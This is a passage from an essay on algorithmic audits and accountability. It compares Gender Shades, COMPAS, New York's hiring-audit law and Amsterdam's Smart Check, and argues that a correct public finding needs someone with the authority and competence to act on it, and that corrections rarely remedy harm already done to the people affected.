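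The companies audited in Gender Shades could also release a new version without anyone else's permission, and the auditors could easily repeat the test. Broward County did not control the formula for COMPAS, and Northpointe did not decide whom the county released, so each could leave the problem to the other. New York's law has a similar weakness because it places its duties on employers, while vendors control the models.

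Authority to stop a system matters most when its operator sees no commercial reason to improve it. Amsterdam's politicians used that authority to stop Smart Check while it was still a pilot. New York's department could impose fines, but it waited for complaints and overlooked problems in documents it already had. The legal duty to publish results achieved little there without someone competent to read them.

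People remember these few cases partly because something happened afterwards. Ojewale and colleagues note that many audits fail to hold anyone accountable, and those audits are harder to find. The cases show that a correct public finding doesn't guarantee a correction, but they don't establish how often one follows.

Even a successful correction may come too late for the people whose cases revealed the fault. Better face classifiers don't undo earlier misclassifications, and suspending a welfare model doesn't compensate the people it wrongly flagged for investigation. If the benefits claimant can get her records, she has an advantage over many of these people, because she can show that her score was below the published threshold without having to prove that the system was unfair. She still needs an appeal body that can read the record and order the agency to pay her.
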